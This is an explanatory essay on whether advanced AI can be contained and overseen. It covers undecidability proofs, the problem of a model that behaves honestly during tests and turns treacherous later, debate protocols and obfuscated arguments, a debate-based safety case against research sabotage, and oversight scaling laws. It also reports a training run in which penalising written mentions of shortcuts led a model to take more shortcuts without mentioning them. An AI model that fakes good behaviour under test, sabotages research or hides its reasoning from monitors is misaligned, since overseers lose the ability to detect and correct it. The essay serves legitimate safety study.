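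The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. By the same reasoning, no checker can always tell whether a phone app will ever delete your photos. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people are right to use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that keeps learning. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support that claim.

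Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control program must never block anything harmless. A checker that blocked whatever it couldn't prove safe would let no harm through, and Turing's result implies only that it would sometimes block harmless programs too. Blocking one harmless action in fifty would be tolerable, but the superintelligence would be useless if the checker blocked nearly all of them.

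Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the paper first came out, nobody could prove that about 40 of the candidates with five internal states would run for ever. But the lack of a general method did not stop an online collaboration from settling all the remaining five-state cases in 2024 with computer-checked proofs.

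### Systems built to be checkable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. Developers can instead build a system from parts with known properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each operation in an ordinary neural network finishes in a limited time, so any finite number of them will also finish.

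If a system always finishes running, its designers can add a judge program that checks each output, releases those that pass, and replaces the rest with a harmless default. For example, a network might estimate the probability that a picture shows a cat, with a final step that forces the answer to lie between 0% and 100%. The designers can be sure that the final answer will be in that range without understanding the network.

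Inspecting outputs as they occur is much more practical than testing every input in advance. An input of only 300 bits, or about 38 characters, has 2^300 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a guarantee about single outputs doesn't cover an agent that runs the network repeatedly, since it might never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the agent's running time, which would also limit what it could do.

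Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this kind of solution. They note that engineers can prove programs correct only in restricted settings, such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence that fights epidemics would have the whole world as its input. This is a good argument against expecting a complete proof of safety. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A judge can easily check that a number is below 100, but not that a new drug or a million lines of code won't hurt anyone. The practical problem is therefore whether a judge can recognise bad work by a system that is better than the judge at that work.

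### Tests that fit endlessly many behaviours

Arvan's argument, published in Scientific American in January 2025, is about testing. Researchers can try a language model in only so many situations, while the situations it might meet are practically endless. Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both give the same answers in every test before that date, so no test can show which of them the developers have built. (The date passed without any AI taking power, which leaves us free to worry about the same model with a later date.)

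Arvan is right that these tests can't distinguish the two models. If developers start 90% confident that their model is honest, they should still be 90% confident after it passes a million tests that either kind would pass. But this doesn't show that the two kinds are equally likely, or that no other evidence could change the odds. Suppose researchers plant hidden triggers in some models, and a method for examining a model's internal workings flags 80% of those models and 5% of honest ones. If the method finds nothing in the developers' model, the chance that it is treacherous falls from 10% to about 2%.

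Arvan replies that examining a model's workings also gives only finite evidence, which infinitely many goals would fit. A more practical worry is that the 80% figure might not apply to triggers that arise by accident, since these may look different from planted ones.

The argument, taken as far as Arvan takes it, would rule out almost all knowledge. Every observation so far fits both "objects fall" and "objects fall until next Tuesday", yet people still rely on physics when they board aeroplanes. The argument would also rule out trusting people, since a babysitter who has been reliable for ten years may have been waiting until the eleventh to misbehave. Arvan thinks that police, armies and social practices keep people's behaviour good enough, but our evidence for that is also finite, and fits a world in which these safeguards stop working tomorrow.

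If developers test a model on a random sample of real use and find no failures, they can put a ceiling on its likely failure rate in such use, as with Gemini's 1,000 compliant runs in the shutdown test. This holds however many other prompts are possible. But developers can't draw test cases from a future in which the model has real power over people, which is the part of Arvan's argument that still stands.

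A capable model with a bad goal has a reason to behave well during tests, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. Laws of physics have no such motive, so the possibility that a model will turn treacherous deserves to be taken more seriously than the possibility that gravity will suddenly change. Developers therefore need evidence that a treacherous model couldn't easily fake.

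### Is full control possible?

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects impossibility results from many fields to support the claim that people can't control advanced AI. One of his arguments is that ordering a perfectly obedient AI to disobey creates a paradox, because nothing it does can count as obeying. This shows that no AI can obey every possible order, but nobody needs an AI that can follow that one.

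Yampolskiy's survey also reports that confining AI in an isolated environment was found "unlikely to be successful, meaning powerful AI systems are uncontainable". But "unlikely to be successful" doesn't mean "uncontainable", because unlikely things can happen and engineers can sometimes make them more likely. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof box "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because a system that can't send out any information can't answer questions, so any useful system carries some risk. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs.

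So no method can guarantee the safety of every possible AI, and testing alone can't guarantee the safety of any particular one. But people might still get good evidence about a system they design to be easy to check. How good that evidence can be depends on how far a judge's abilities can be extended.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that weaker judges can supervise more capable systems. One of the best-studied methods uses competition between AI systems to encourage honesty. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue in front of a human. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the human rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The systems choose their own answers and can choose the same one.

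The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how that could be true. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168.

The rules require Alice to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 169, so at least one must be wrong. She says 96 up to 500 and 73 above it. The other debater, Bob, knows that there are only 95 up to 500, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, into 53 up to 250 and 43 from 251 to 500, and Bob challenges the 43, because the true number is 42. After ten splits only 437 is left. Alice has to insist that it is prime, and Bob points out that it is 19 × 23.

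The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check one multiplication. Forty splits would be enough for the primes up to a trillion. If Alice tells the truth at the start, Bob has no winning challenge, so her best strategy is to be honest.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their judge can do only a "polynomial" amount of work, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check answers to problems in the class NP if they come with short evidence. By watching a perfectly played debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. One PSPACE problem is perfect play in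 a version of Go with a limited number of moves. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two professionals finish the game.

The theorem, which Irving and colleagues treat as an analogy, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%, but only to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't forge them, which made honesty easier to defend than it would be in most arguments.

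When a human judges a debate, a lie fails only if the opponent finds the flaw (probability f) and the judge then accepts the correction (probability j). Suppose the liar wins in all other cases. An honest debater wins half the time against an equally good honest opponent, so lying wins more often than honesty if f × j is below 0.5. If f and j are both 0.9, the liar wins only 19% of debates. If f falls to 0.5 and j stays at 0.9, the liar wins 55%.

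Irving and colleagues worry about j because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggest using several judges or training people to judge better. Later researchers found a way for a liar to reduce f.

### Arguments with hidden flaws

In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes found that a dishonest debater could break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody could find the mistake in the argument. Even if both sides knew there was one, the honest debater couldn't point to it, and so lost. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

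A related weakness of the original theory was that the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps, far more than any real computer could manage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the liar can use exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. A programmer, for example, would have to document every piece of the code in advance.

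*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the short debates. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim in the same way. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Bob can therefore assign low probabilities to the claims in a tangled argument without having to find the error, and Alice can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

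The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't much change the probability of its conclusion. If her argument needs 200 independent steps all to be right, it holds with probability 82% when each step has a 99.9% chance, but only 13% when each has a 99% chance. No human judge could reliably tell 99.9% from 99%. An argument that needs any three of five independent tests to be right is more stable. If Bob lowers the probability of each test from 80% to 75%, the probability of the conclusion falls only from 94% to 90%.

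An honest Bob wins on average against false arguments, even unstable ones, and needs about as much computing power as Alice. The rules therefore err on the side of caution, like a checker that blocks whatever it can't prove safe. Nobody knows how many of the arguments people care about have a stable version. The main theorem in an earlier version of the proof was wrong because of how the researchers had defined stability. They missed the error at first, and three of them later found and fixed it.

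### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs four claims:

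1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters that play this well give dishonest or mistaken answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. So few bad answers can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 could fail if a model deliberately avoided some winning arguments, so that training never reinforced them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out, though they list several ideas. Claim 2 requires both debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments and human judgements that are reliable enough on the small questions that end each debate.

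Claim 4 restricts the argument to low-stakes work, in which a few mistakes can do only a little damage. Suppose the AI answers 1,000 research questions before its next round of training, and 1% of the answers are bad. If each bad answer wastes a week of someone's time, the company loses ten weeks of work. A 1% error rate would be intolerable if one bad answer could kill thousands of people.

Buhl and colleagues describe a cautious setting. The research agent works in an offline data centre that the developers reset after each task, the questions exclude value judgements, and the AI isn't extremely superhuman. Even so, if one of the ten bad answers is about whether the company's next model is safe, the damage could be much greater than a lost week. A dishonest AI might also lie only on the questions that matter most. Buhl and colleagues say that a strong case isn't possible yet, and they discuss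 how to extend the argument to higher stakes.

### How far ahead can the debaters be?

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Buhl and colleagues report that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but hasn't done so when the debaters and judge know about the same amount. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges became more accurate as training made the debaters better at winning. They did not become more accurate when a single model was trained to persuade them without an opponent.

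This is encouraging evidence that the opponent matters. But the debater's only advantage over the judge is having read the story, which it can quote. A superintelligence would also think better than the judge, who might not follow its reasoning even with all the facts available.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between two AI systems. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. In their debate game, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third model chose the winner. They estimate that a judge 400 points below the debaters would pick the right side 51.7% of the time, and that this figure approaches 50%, the rate for random guessing, as the gap widens.

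The other finding about debate is more encouraging. On most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges, while stronger debaters weren't noticeably better at fooling judges. This suggests that working to improve judges could be worthwhile. The estimates also have large uncertainties. The models, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points from weakest to strongest, so the figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. Each set had only 20 questions, and the debates followed much simpler rules than the prover-estimator version.

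One way to deal with a large gap is to divide it into steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed. In the simplest version of the model by Engels and colleagues, if G is the total gap, n is the number of steps and A is the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

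[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n.

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Dividing the gap into steps helps only if the task favours the overseer, as factoring does, because checking the factors by multiplying is easier than finding them. Beyond a certain number, extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed, because each is another chance to fail. The 51.7% estimate for debate already assumes the best number of steps. Even the best figure in the table falls far short of the safety people expect of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note, for example, that the US standard for nuclear reactors is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

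### When oversight teaches concealment

Overseers have an easier source of evidence than debate, at least for now. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it. But penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat can make its reasoning less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

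If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took silently roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. An overseer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence, though from one small run, that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The penalty exerts a pressure like that of an imperfect safeguard, which lets the AI systems that are best at evading it multiply.

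Debate could have the same problem if judges rewarded arguments for sounding honest. But in a debate, the opponent gains by exposing what the other side left out, whereas nothing in Google's run rewarded anyone for finding a shortcut the model hadn't mentioned. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they find in the finished work, but they can't punish the model for describing a bad plan in its written reasoning if they want that reasoning to remain useful as a warning.
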